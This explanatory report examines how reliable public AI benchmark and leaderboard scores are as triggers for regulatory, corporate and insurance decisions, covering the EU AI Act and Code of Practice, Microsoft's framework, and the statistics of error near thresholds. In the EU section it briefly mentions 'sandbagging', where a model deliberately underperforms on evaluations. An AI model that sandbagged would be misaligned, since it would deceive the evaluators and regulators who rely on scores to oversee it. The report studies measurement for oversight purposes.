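# Reliability of public AI leaderboard numbers as triggers for institutional decisions

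## What a leaderboard number is and what it means to act on one

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI models. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their benchmark scores or by users' votes. Developers quote the scores when they announce a model, journalists repeat them, and officials and buyers use them to judge how much AI has advanced. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on how institutions measure AI, calls the benchmark score "a governance instrument" because it is the main way people compare and contest claims about what AI can do.

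Some institutions tie an action to a leaderboard number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which one AI developer committed to a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models exceed 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public set of competitive programming problems. Such a rule is a trigger, meaning that it requires a stated action when a measured number reaches a stated value, the threshold. Whether a trigger works depends on how the model's score is produced.

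### From a model to a published score

One example is testing gpt-oss, a language model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions with four options each. Few benchmarks are simpler, but *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tests models independently of their developers, finds that testers have choices to make at every step.

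The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to define the ability they want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions, before they pick a test (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability people take it to measure. GPQA Diamond scores have fairly high construct validity as a measure of answering hard multiple-choice science questions, but their validity as a measure of doing science is much more doubtful.

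The evaluator then needs access to the model, usually through a company that hosts it, and the access route can change the result. On one route to gpt-oss, the reasoning effort setting did not reach the host, and Epoch AI measured the same performance at low, medium and high effort.

The evaluator then chooses the prompt and the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Four popular software packages for running GPQA Diamond use different instructions and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. On tests where the model has to carry out a task, such as repairing a program, the evaluator also chooses a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model prompts, tools and repeated attempts. All these choices contribute to elicitation, the effort to get the best performance a model can give.

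A program grades GPQA Diamond by looking for an answer letter in the required format, and it gives no credit if it finds none. Epoch AI's benchmarking hub lists an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, at 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The model lost points for formatting its answers incorrectly.

Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, evaluators repeat the test and average the results. With *n* questions and *R* runs, the score is the number of correct answers divided by *n* × *R*. For most models, Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond 16 times and reports the mean plus or minus one standard error (the typical size of the random error in a measured score). Each of the test's 198 questions accounts for about half a percentage point. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about twelve questions.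 It judged the differences too small to be statistically significant on such a short test, and saw just as much variation when it kept the prompt and temperature the same.

When the model's own developer then publishes the result, the score is self-reported and may differ from an outside evaluator's. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3. Epoch AI suspected different settings but could not identify the cause, because published scores often omit the prompt and temperature used.

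A leaderboard publishes the figure under its own rules about which models and results to admit. By the time an official or an underwriter reads it, the test settings are usually missing, and the reader sees only a percentage next to a name. The reader then infers an ability from that percentage. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, uses GPQA to show how this inference goes wrong when a good score on multiple-choice science questions is turned into a claim about "reasoning". It advises readers to ask what the claim is, what the developer tested, and whether the two match.

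### Accuracy, ratings and indexes

The gpt-oss figure is an accuracy, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right. Accuracy is the easiest kind of public number to interpret. A score of 77% on GPQA Diamond means about 152 correct answers out of 198, and it will mean the same next year if nobody changes the questions or the settings. The drawback of accuracy is that it no longer separates the best models once they all score near the maximum, which evaluators call saturation.

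A rating is a different sort of thing. On the website Arena, people put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, then finds the set of numbers, one per model, that best fits all the votes, so that the gap between two models' numbers predicts how often voters will prefer one to the other. Arena's *FAQ* compares the result to the Elo ratings of chess players. On the chess scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

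1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. In an example from 2025 data, LMArena's *Arena-Rank* (LMArena is Arena's earlier name) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1124, with a 95% confidence interval from 1118 to 1131. That looks precise, and as a measure of voters' preferences it is. But votes fix only the gaps between models. The level at which the scale sits is a convention, so 1124 on its own means nothing, and a rule that fired at a rating of, say, 1200 would partly depend on how the leaderboard's operators had anchored the scale.

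An index combines several benchmarks into one figure. The Intelligence Index, published by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average of nine tests as of November 2026, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter, and individual tests count for between 5% and 15%. The most heavily weighted knowledge-work test, a set of simulated office projects, has its own rating scale. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's rating and divides by 2,000 before applying the 15% weight, so a model rated 1,000 gains 3.75 index points from the test. Readers can't tell from the headline figure how this conversion works, or whether a model earned its points in coding or in science.

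Index scores also change when their makers change the scoring method. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade some of its tests, and scores rose slightly although the models under test had not changed. The ranking stayed largely the same, so someone choosing between models would hardly have noticed, but the rise could have triggered a rule with a fixed threshold.

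Epoch AI uses a different method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It first rescales each multiple-choice test so that guessing counts as zero, which turns a raw 77% on a four-option test into (77 − 25) / 75, or 69%. It then takes each model's highest score across the available settings, because it wants to measure the upper end of what the model can do. Artificial Analysis instead standardises the test conditions, which suits comparisons between models. Both choices are defensible, and a rule that cites "the index score" depends on the method behind whichever index its author happened to pick.

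### A score as evidence and a score as a trigger

An institution that uses a score as evidence weighs it alongside other things, such as further tests, incident reports and expert judgement. If it uses the score as a trigger, it decides in advance what to do when the score reaches a set level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the same distinction between thresholds that "inform" a decision and thresholds that "determine" it. The paper recommends that limits on the estimated risk of harm only inform decisions for now, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. It recommends that companies base the decisions themselves mainly on thresholds for a model's capabilities, which evaluators can measure with less uncertainty.

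The action that a leaderboard number triggers can be small. Crossing a threshold might oblige a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more thorough tests. A noisy number can safely trigger steps like these even when it is too unreliable to trigger a ban.

Much of the thinking about triggers for AI goes back to if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes these as promises that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place. Its main example of X, a "tripwire capability", is the ability to advise an untrained person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The ideal test would give novices the model and some basic equipment, and compare their success at building the weapon with that of a control group. No one can run that experiment, so evaluators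 can either have volunteers do analogous laboratory work with harmless materials, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which is quick.

The quick test is deliberately easier than the capability it stands for. A model that does badly on the questions, despite a serious attempt at elicitation, probably could not replace an expert adviser, so a low score is decent evidence of safety. A high score is weak evidence of danger, because the model might just be good at exam questions. A trigger on such a test will therefore tend to fire before the dangerous capability arrives. The Carnegie Endowment piece counts this "buffer" as a virtue, though somebody bears the burden of acting early whenever the capability turns out to be a long way off.

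### Why institutions want a public number

Public leaderboard scores are attractive as triggers for decisions because they are cheap and visible. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Using a public score costs even less than running a benchmark, since somebody else has already paid for the test. The regulator, the company, its competitors and the press all see the same figure, and none of them needs confidential documents to know that a model has crossed a threshold.

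A well-documented public number is also hard to dispute. For most of the tests it runs itself, Epoch AI posts the model's answers and how the software graded them, and LMArena has released the code that computes its ratings. A developer who disputes a score has to say what is wrong with it, which is much harder than disputing a panel's overall impression.

The best argument, to my mind's-eye reader in a ministry or an insurer, would probably be that a threshold can be fixed in advance.

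Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they know how large it is. Setting a limit beforehand leaves less room for such reasoning and makes it more likely that somebody acts on the result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) likewise recommends that experts agree on thresholds while they design a test, before there are results to argue over.

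There is also a serious case against scores. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that the number a regulator uses to decide which models deserve scrutiny should track risk, cost little to measure, resist manipulation, be open to outside checks and be available early. They chose training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, and rejected capability tests for this first filter because evaluators cannot run them easily or early enough. They did see a place for capability tests later, in deciding which protections a model needs. However, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds a clear lack of consensus on whether compute thresholds are any good.

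Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), which draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users, recommends presenting benchmark results as inputs to decisions, not as absolutes. An institution that uses a result as a trigger deliberately departs from that advice. It gives up some discretion in order to commit in advance, which is worthwhile only if the number is reliable enough.

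### False alarms, misses and where they come from

A trigger may or may not fire, and the ability or risk it stands for may or may not be present, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Trigger fires | Trigger does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability or risk present** | Correct action | Miss |
| **Ability or risk absent** | False alarm | Correct inaction |

Lowering the threshold turns some misses into correct actions, and some correct inaction into false alarms. Raising it does the reverse. Heim and Koessler describe the same bind for compute: a low threshold may catch too many models and a high one too few. Only a better measurement reduces both errors together, and what counts as better depends on what is wrong with the number. A simple formula separates the possibilities:

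published score today = true score *d* months ago + bias + random error.

Here, the true score is the average score that the best model at the time would get on a sound test of the ability in question.

Random error moves a score up or down by chance, which can cause a false alarm or a miss, mostly for models close to the threshold. If someone had set a threshold of 77% for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, some of Epoch AI's averages would have triggered it and others would not. Using more questions and more runs reduces this error.

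Bias shifts scores in the same direction on every run. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, inflates scores and causes false alarms, while poor elicitation lowers them and causes misses. Repeating the test does not reduce bias, so the average of a hundred runs of a contaminated test will be precise but still inflated.

When a leaderboard number lags behind what models can do, a decision triggered by it comes late. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* limits the leaderboard to models generally available to the public, so a model that its developer uses only internally has no public rating there, however capable it is. Suppose the true score rises by three points a month and the public number runs four months behind. The number is then twelve points too low on the day it appears, even if the measurement was perfect. The rule will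 eventually trigger, but perhaps after the event it was meant to prevent.

A remedy for one error can worsen another. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms from random error also makes an agency act later, and waiting for more test runs adds to the delay. A government, insurer or firm that binds itself to a fixed public score is exposed to all these errors at once. How large are they in practice? Would they lead it to act too early, too late or in response to random error? Which rules would do better?

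## Rules and company policies that already refer to benchmark scores

Few decisions currently depend on a benchmark score alone, and errors in a score do the most harm where the decision depends on it most. Under the European Union's rules for the most advanced models, a model can lose an exemption from outside testing if its score is too high. At Microsoft, specialists look more closely at models with high scores. Elsewhere in EU law, benchmarks are one of several factors for officials to consider.

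These rules and policies make almost no use of public leaderboards. The company that built the model usually runs the benchmarks and interprets the results, so its numbers can have all the same errors as public scores, without the visibility that makes public scores attractive.

### An exemption that depends on scores

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drew up. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary but adequate for this purpose in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, xAI has signed only the safety chapter,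 and Meta is not listed as a signatory. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying duties on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Appendix 2 of the chapter lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it compares well with a "safe reference model". The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. Under the chapter, every company must consider four risks: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

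A reference model must have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have gone through a full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Then come the scores. On relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, the new model's scores must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". For every benchmark, in other words,

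new score ≤ reference score + *e*,

where *e* is the negligible margin. A single benchmark above the line is enough to fail the condition, although the company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. A slightly high score therefore leaves the company some room to argue.

Low scores aren't sufficient either. The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. It must also know of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that it could expect to raise the risk materially. A model that matches the reference model on every benchmark but has weaker safeguards could fail this second condition.

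Samwald and colleagues also require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what the company knows about the reference model. It is hard to see how this fits with the negligible margin of error. A lenient company could let the new model score slightly above the reference model, while a cautious one could insist on a score clearly below it:

new score ≤ reference score − *s*,

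where *s* is the safety margin. The chapter gives no number for *e* or *s*. If the reference model scored 77% and the new model 78%, the lenient company would pass it, the cautious one would fail it, and both could cite Appendix 2.

The margin matters more because *all* the scores must stay below the line. Suppose a company tests an identical copy of the reference model on five benchmarks. Because of random error, each new score is about equally likely to land above or below the old one. With no margin and independent errors, the copy would pass on all five benchmarks only about once in 32 attempts (1/2⁵). The rule therefore needs a margin, and its size should depend on how noisy each benchmark is.

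For a risk on which the model qualifies for the exemption, the company does not need independent outside evaluators to test the model. It also does not have to give such evaluators free access after release, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model qualifies on every risk the company has identified, the company can skip the report updates otherwise required at least every six months for its most capable models. It does not have to publish a summary of its report on a qualifying model, and if all its models qualify, it does not have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

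The company still has to send the AI Office a report on the model and explain how it met the conditions. Officials can check that explanation, but the public and outside evaluators see much less.

Developers usually want high scores on a leaderboard, but here they want low ones. The company also picks the relevant benchmarks and runs them itself. As a safeguard, the code requires it to follow the same rules as in its main evaluations, including state-of-the-art elicitation and precautions against "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. But because the exemption removes the outside evaluators, the AI Office is the main check on whether the company tests the model properly.

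A miss is worse than a false alarm, which is a good reason to prefer the cautious reading. In a false alarm, a harmless model scores slightly too high and its developer has to arrange outside testing. The code's suggested time for most evaluations is at least 20 business days, so this means perhaps a month of work. In a miss, a more dangerous model avoids outside testing altogether.

A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference only for models that score no higher, so most new frontier models can't use one. A leading model can qualify only once an equally strong model has gone through the full process. The rule is weakest when a reference model loses its status, because the company then has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped, and the new model can stay on sale during that time.

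In another comparison between models, the code exempts a model from the chapter's security requirements, which protect it against theft, if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that thieves gain little by stealing a model worse than a free one. Samwald and colleagues mention no scores and name no benchmark for this comparison. A leaderboard that ranks downloadable and closed models together would be tempting evidence, but a model can rank lower overall and still be better at, for example, cyberattacks.

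### Benchmarks and compute in the AI Act

The Act itself gives benchmarks a weaker role. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of July 2026, a model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Officials assess these with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks", but the article sets no score. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve, and any fixed score would soon be out of date.

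The Commission can also designate a model itself, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists seven criteria that the Commission "shall take into account". The fifth covers benchmarks and other evaluations of what the model can do, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. The others include the model's size, its training data and its number of users. Under one of them, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. The annex sets no similar threshold for benchmarks, so officials must consider the scores, but no score obliges them to designate a model.

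In practice, training compute determines which models come under these rules. Article 51 presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A company can estimate this figure before training begins, and it does not depend on the prompt, scaffold or grader. This is much of the reason Heim and Koessler preferred compute as a first filter. But compute becomes a weaker guide to ability every year, because better algorithms let developers get more ability from the same amount. A fixed threshold then covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, and may miss a capable model that needed less compute. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission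 had not committed to updating it. The figure was still 10²⁵ in late July. Compute has little random error and is harder to distort than a benchmark score, but it measures ability less directly.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says a company may contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not present systemic risk, using benchmark results or scaling laws as evidence. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from inputs such as compute. Here too the company benefits from low scores, but the Commission weighs them along with other evidence, so a difference of a point or two should rarely change the result.

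One proposal would give scores much more power. In a study for the Commission, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose identifying high-impact capabilities with a combined benchmark score. They start from the results of existing models on tests such as GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro (a broad set of multiple-choice questions) and HumanEval (a set of short programming problems). A statistical method called principal components analysis then looks for the weighted combination of scores that best captures how the models differ. With weights *w* and benchmark scores *s*, the result has the form

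combined score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ.

The authority would choose a reference model, and the threshold would be based on that model's result.

Combining benchmarks makes a fluke on one test matter less than it would under a single-test threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues also want a multidisciplinary expert group to oversee the choice of tests, with an update every six months, and suggest measures to stop companies from underperforming on purpose. Statistics cannot determine which reference model the authority should choose, and they rightly leave that to considerations of law, policy and risk. The combination that best separates models also may not be the one that best tracks danger. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, sets a demanding standard by calling for benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of both capabilities and systemic risk.

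Another study for the Commission, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a "dual-trigger" approach that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks, which it acknowledges are still in development.

Neither idea looks close to becoming law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) described an internal Commission note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk.

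### Scores that lead to a closer look

Companies have more freedom than legislators to change their tests, and some use benchmarks to decide which models need expensive scrutiny. Under the February 2026 version of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, Microsoft uses benchmarks to screen any of its models that fall under the frontier AI rules of the EU, California or New York. It also screens models that it has fine-tuned (trained further) with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. In the EU's case, compute therefore largely determines which models Microsoft screens.

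The benchmarks test general abilities: reasoning of several kinds, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft treats these abilities, which are not dangerous in themselves, as precursors of dangerous ones, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. It runs the screen during the main phase of training, after that phase, after later refinements, and before deployment, then at least every six months.

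Microsoft gives a model a deeper assessment if it shows "frontier capabilities", but its framework doesn't state what score counts as frontier. The best models should typically score below 70% on the benchmarks it uses. GPQA Diamond would fail that condition, since even the freely downloadable gpt-oss averaged 74% to 80% in Epoch AI's runs. Each benchmark must also have enough prompts to allow for random variation in the model's answers.

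The 70% rule keeps the screen informative, but it also means that Microsoft adds and retires tests over time. A threshold of 60% on one of them would be useful only until that test was retired. A phrase like "frontier capabilities" still applies when the tests change, but outsiders can't tell when the trigger should have fired. The developer that promised full dangerous-capability tests at 50% on LiveCodeBench chose a trigger that anyone can check, but it depends on one ageing set of programming problems.

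In the deeper assessment, specialists test for the dangerous abilities directly. They fine-tune the model and give it tools and scaffolds to get its best performance, and they consider how much it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. They then rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. Most of these levels are defined in words. A model is a high risk for weapons if, for example, it gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert who wants to develop and deliver a new biological or chemical threat. The autonomy scale is closer to a measurement, running from software tasks that take a person less than an hour, through a few hours of work, to tasks worth several days.

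Models rated high or critical need further review and safeguards before release, and executives make the final decision. The benchmark score starts this process but doesn't determine the outcome, so random error in the score does limited damage. A false alarm takes up specialists' time. A miss is more serious because the model skips the deeper assessment, though it is screened again within six months.

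Any screen of general abilities is likely to have trouble with specialised models. A model trained on a great deal of biology might do poorly on spatial reasoning and software engineering but still help someone make a weapon. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early indicator for now, but intends to move towards testing for the dangerous abilities directly as those tests mature.

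The EU code contains a looser version of the same arrangement. Companies that sign it run quick evaluations throughout a model's life, at points they may define by time, compute or stage of development. The results can lead to a broader or full assessment.

### Why company thresholds are rarely numbers

Microsoft defends its verbal thresholds by arguing that the science is young and flexibility is valuable. Most of the industry also uses verbal thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, graded twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on quantitative risk thresholds.

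The companies did just as badly on the more basic task of defining their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they are willing to accept. All twelve scored below 25%. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI, which puts numbers on the harm it wants to prevent, with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. None of the twelve expressed its tolerance as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. OpenAI, for instance, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it is unclear what probability of such an event OpenAI would accept.

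This matters for anyone who wants to set a threshold on a benchmark. Suppose a company would accept a chance *T* of a given disaster per year, and that *p*(*s*) is the yearly chance of that disaster if the company releases a model that scores *s*. The threshold should then be the score at which

*p*(*s*) = *T*.

Without *T*, the company has no target, and even with it, the company needs a credible estimate of *p*(*s*), which is harder to get. A threshold of 50% on a coding test may be a sensible guess, but nobody can say what level of risk it corresponds to.

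The researchers marked what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and turning vague policies into percentages takes judgement. The standard was also demanding, as the best overall mark was 34% and the median 18%. Aviation and nuclear power, by comparison, had decades of accidents to learn from. Still, the finding about risk tolerance hardly depends on the markers' judgement, because it is easy to check whether a document states a probability. The study came out before Microsoft's latest revision of its framework, which still relies on qualitative thresholds.

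There is a decent argument for leaving numbers out, since a precise threshold on a poor measurement can force a bad decision, while a company that uses judgement can allow for a faulty test. But judgement also makes it easy for a company to relax a limit when a valuable product is about to exceed it. The study found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company has broken its promise.

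OpenAI is a partial exception because its threshold for AI that improves AI directly measures the speed of AI progress. The threshold is met when a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. The threshold doesn't specify what counts as a generational improvement, and deciding that would probably involve a benchmark or an index.

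### Insurers

Insurers appear to rely on public leaderboards even less than regulators and AI companies do. There is no well-known case of an insurer tying a premium, an exclusion or a payout to a leaderboard score.

This makes sense given what insurers need to know. Suppose a bank wants cover for mistakes by its customer-service chatbot. A simple estimate of the yearly loss is

number of conversations × share with a costly error × average cost of an error.

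If a bank's chatbot handles 100,000 conversations and each error costs €50 on average, the expected loss is €50,000 at an error rate of 1% and €150,000 at 3%. A leaderboard reports an error rate on different questions, without the bank's instructions, documents and safeguards. Testing the chatbot on the bank's own cases would be far more useful, especially if the bank's insurer repeated the test whenever the underlying model changed.

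It is unclear how a high score should affect the price of insurance. A more capable model may make fewer everyday mistakes but do more damage if someone misuses it. Depending on what the policy covers, a high score could therefore support a lower premium or an exclusion.

### How would a law measure "much stronger"?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to slow down and for third-party evaluators to play a part (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). In November, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, which would make the delay depend on a comparison between models.

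A law along these lines would need a test for "much stronger", and a public leaderboard could not provide one in time. The wait applies to a model's use inside the company, which can begin before the public has access. Arena, for example, ranks only generally available models. The score would have to come from the developer or from an outside evaluator with early access.

The law could require a wait whenever a new model beats the old one by at least a fixed number of percentage points on a chosen benchmark. But equal gains can mean different things. A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half. Near the top of the scale, a new model could be much stronger but have almost no points left to gain. An index that keeps adding harder tests would avoid that problem, but its makers would have some control over when the law applies. For example,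 Artificial Analysis raised scores slightly just by changing its graders.

Legislators could instead look at how much the new model speeds up a company's research. That is closest to the worry behind the proposal, but it is hard for outsiders to measure, and the company that would have to wait holds most of the evidence.

If the law compared each model only with the one before it, a company could also avoid the wait by building a series of models, each a little stronger than the last. The EU code partly addresses this in Appendix 2, which requires a newer reference model to have gone through the full risk assessment itself. A law on waiting could similarly compare every new model with the last one that had completed a wait, so that small gains would add up until they triggered the rule. The law would still depend on the difference between two measured scores, which contains the random error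 of both.

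## Random error near a threshold

A model that scores 80% on a test today might score 78% on the same test tomorrow, or 83% on an equally good test with different questions. This variation hardly matters when the score is far from the threshold, but when it is close, chance can determine whether the trigger fires, and simple arithmetic shows how often.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has probability *p* of answering any given question correctly. Each question scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so the average is *p* and the variance, the average squared distance from that average, is

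*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The variance of an average of *n* independent questions is *n* times smaller. Its square root is the standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a model that gets 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or 2.8 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, or 5.6 points either way. A published 80% is therefore compatible with a true rate of 75% or 85%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, because the number of questions is under the square root.

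The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and on some tests they aren't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, cites MGSM, a school mathematics test whose 2,500 questions are 250 problems translated into several languages. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. Allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones.

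### Which questions, and which answers

The standard error combines two kinds of luck. The test's makers could have picked other questions that were just as suitable, and some selections would have suited the model better. The model could also have answered the same questions differently on another run. If the model answers every question *K* times, Miller's breakdown of the variance is

variance of the score = (*V*questions + *V*answers / *K*) / *n*.

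*V*questions measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and *V*answers measures how much its answers to the same question vary. Repeated runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs per question then remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and additional runs can remove at most two-thirds.

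*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. The results fitted well to a simple curve on which a model gets most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. That curve implies that the variance splits evenly between the choice of questions and the model's answers. At 80% on GPQA Diamond, each would contribute a standard error of about 2.0 points. Averaging sixteen runs would cut the part due to the answers to 0.5 points, but the total would only fall from 2.8 to 2.1.

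Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more stable, but it mostly replaces variation in the answers with variation between questions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that variation in the answers dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and variation between questions dominated at 0.2, while the total was similar. At the lower temperature, a model that would have got a question right 60% of the time gets it right almost every time, and one that would have got it right 40% of the time is almost always wrong.

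Which of the two errors matters depends on what the rule is about. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its February 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". A rule worded as "80% on GPQA Diamond" refers to benchmark accuracy, and because the questions are fixed, the main random error is in the answers. A rule that treats 80% as a sign that a model can handle graduate-level science refers to generalized accuracy, so both errors count. NIST analysed 22 models and notes that two of them may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy.

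Using the same questions on every run doesn't remove the error that comes from which questions were chosen. If the 198 questions happen to be two points too easy for a certain kind of model, every such model will score two points too high on every run, and repeating the test won't reveal the error.

Epoch AI reported a score of 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a standard error of 3 points. With the usual 16 runs, variation in the model's answers between runs could account for at most 0.9 points, so most of the standard error must come from the choice of questions. Another 16 runs on the same test would probably give a result much closer to 55% than the error bar implies.

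### Crossing the line by luck

Suppose a rule takes effect when a model scores 80% on GPQA Diamond, and one model's true rate of correct answers on questions of this kind is 77%. The standard error is 3.0 points, so the threshold is about one standard error above the true rate. The model needs 159 correct answers and averages between 152 and 153. It will reach 159 by luck about 15% of the time.

More runs help a great deal if the rule is only about the fixed test, and much less if it is about ability in general. With the error split evenly between questions and answers, the chances of a false alarm are roughly these:

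| What is truly 77% | One run | Average of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's long-run average on these 198 questions | 8% | Practically zero |
| Its ability on questions of this kind | 15% | 8% |

Rules are rarely about one model, though. If ten models all have a true rate of 77%, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 80% on a single run is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

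So a rule that fires when *any* model reaches 80% would probably fire even though none of the ten has a true score that high. Leaderboards can include far more than ten models, and Arena's text leaderboard lists more than 300.

In practice the errors are partly dependent, because all ten models answer the same questions. When Wang plotted results by question, models with similar overall scores tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a selection that is easy for one is probably easy for the others. Suppose the models share all of the error from the selection of questions, which is half the variance, and none of the error from randomness in their answers. The chance of at least one false alarm then falls from 80% to about 54%.

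Even when models' errors are dependent because they answer the same questions, an average of one and a half models out of ten still cross the threshold by luck. The dependence bunches these crossings together, so it is more common for no model to cross and also for several to cross at once. An official who sees four models pass 80% in the same month may take the fourth as confirmation of the first, when all four benefited from the same easy questions.

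One model can also get several chances to cross the threshold. If five evaluators each run the fixed test once and the rule accepts any published score, a model with a long-run average of 77% has about a one in three chance of triggering the rule. A developer that publishes the best of many private versions benefits from the same effect.

Statisticians require stronger evidence for each comparison when they make more of them. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies such a correction to every pair of models, including pairs the user might have preferred to leave out. A trigger would need a similar correction. If an agency will accept a 5% chance of any false alarm across ten models, it can allow each model only about a 0.5% chance.

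### How many questions does a three-point margin need?

The answer depends on what the margin has to do. These figures assume one run and independent questions.

| Aim | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| A model at 77% reaches 80% by luck at most 5% of the time | about 530 |
| A 95% interval of 3 points either way around 80% | about 680 |
| A model at 77% reaches 80% by luck at most 1% of the time | about 1,070 |
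| A threshold of 78.5% gives the wrong result at most 5% of the time for models at 77% and at 80% | about 2,130 |

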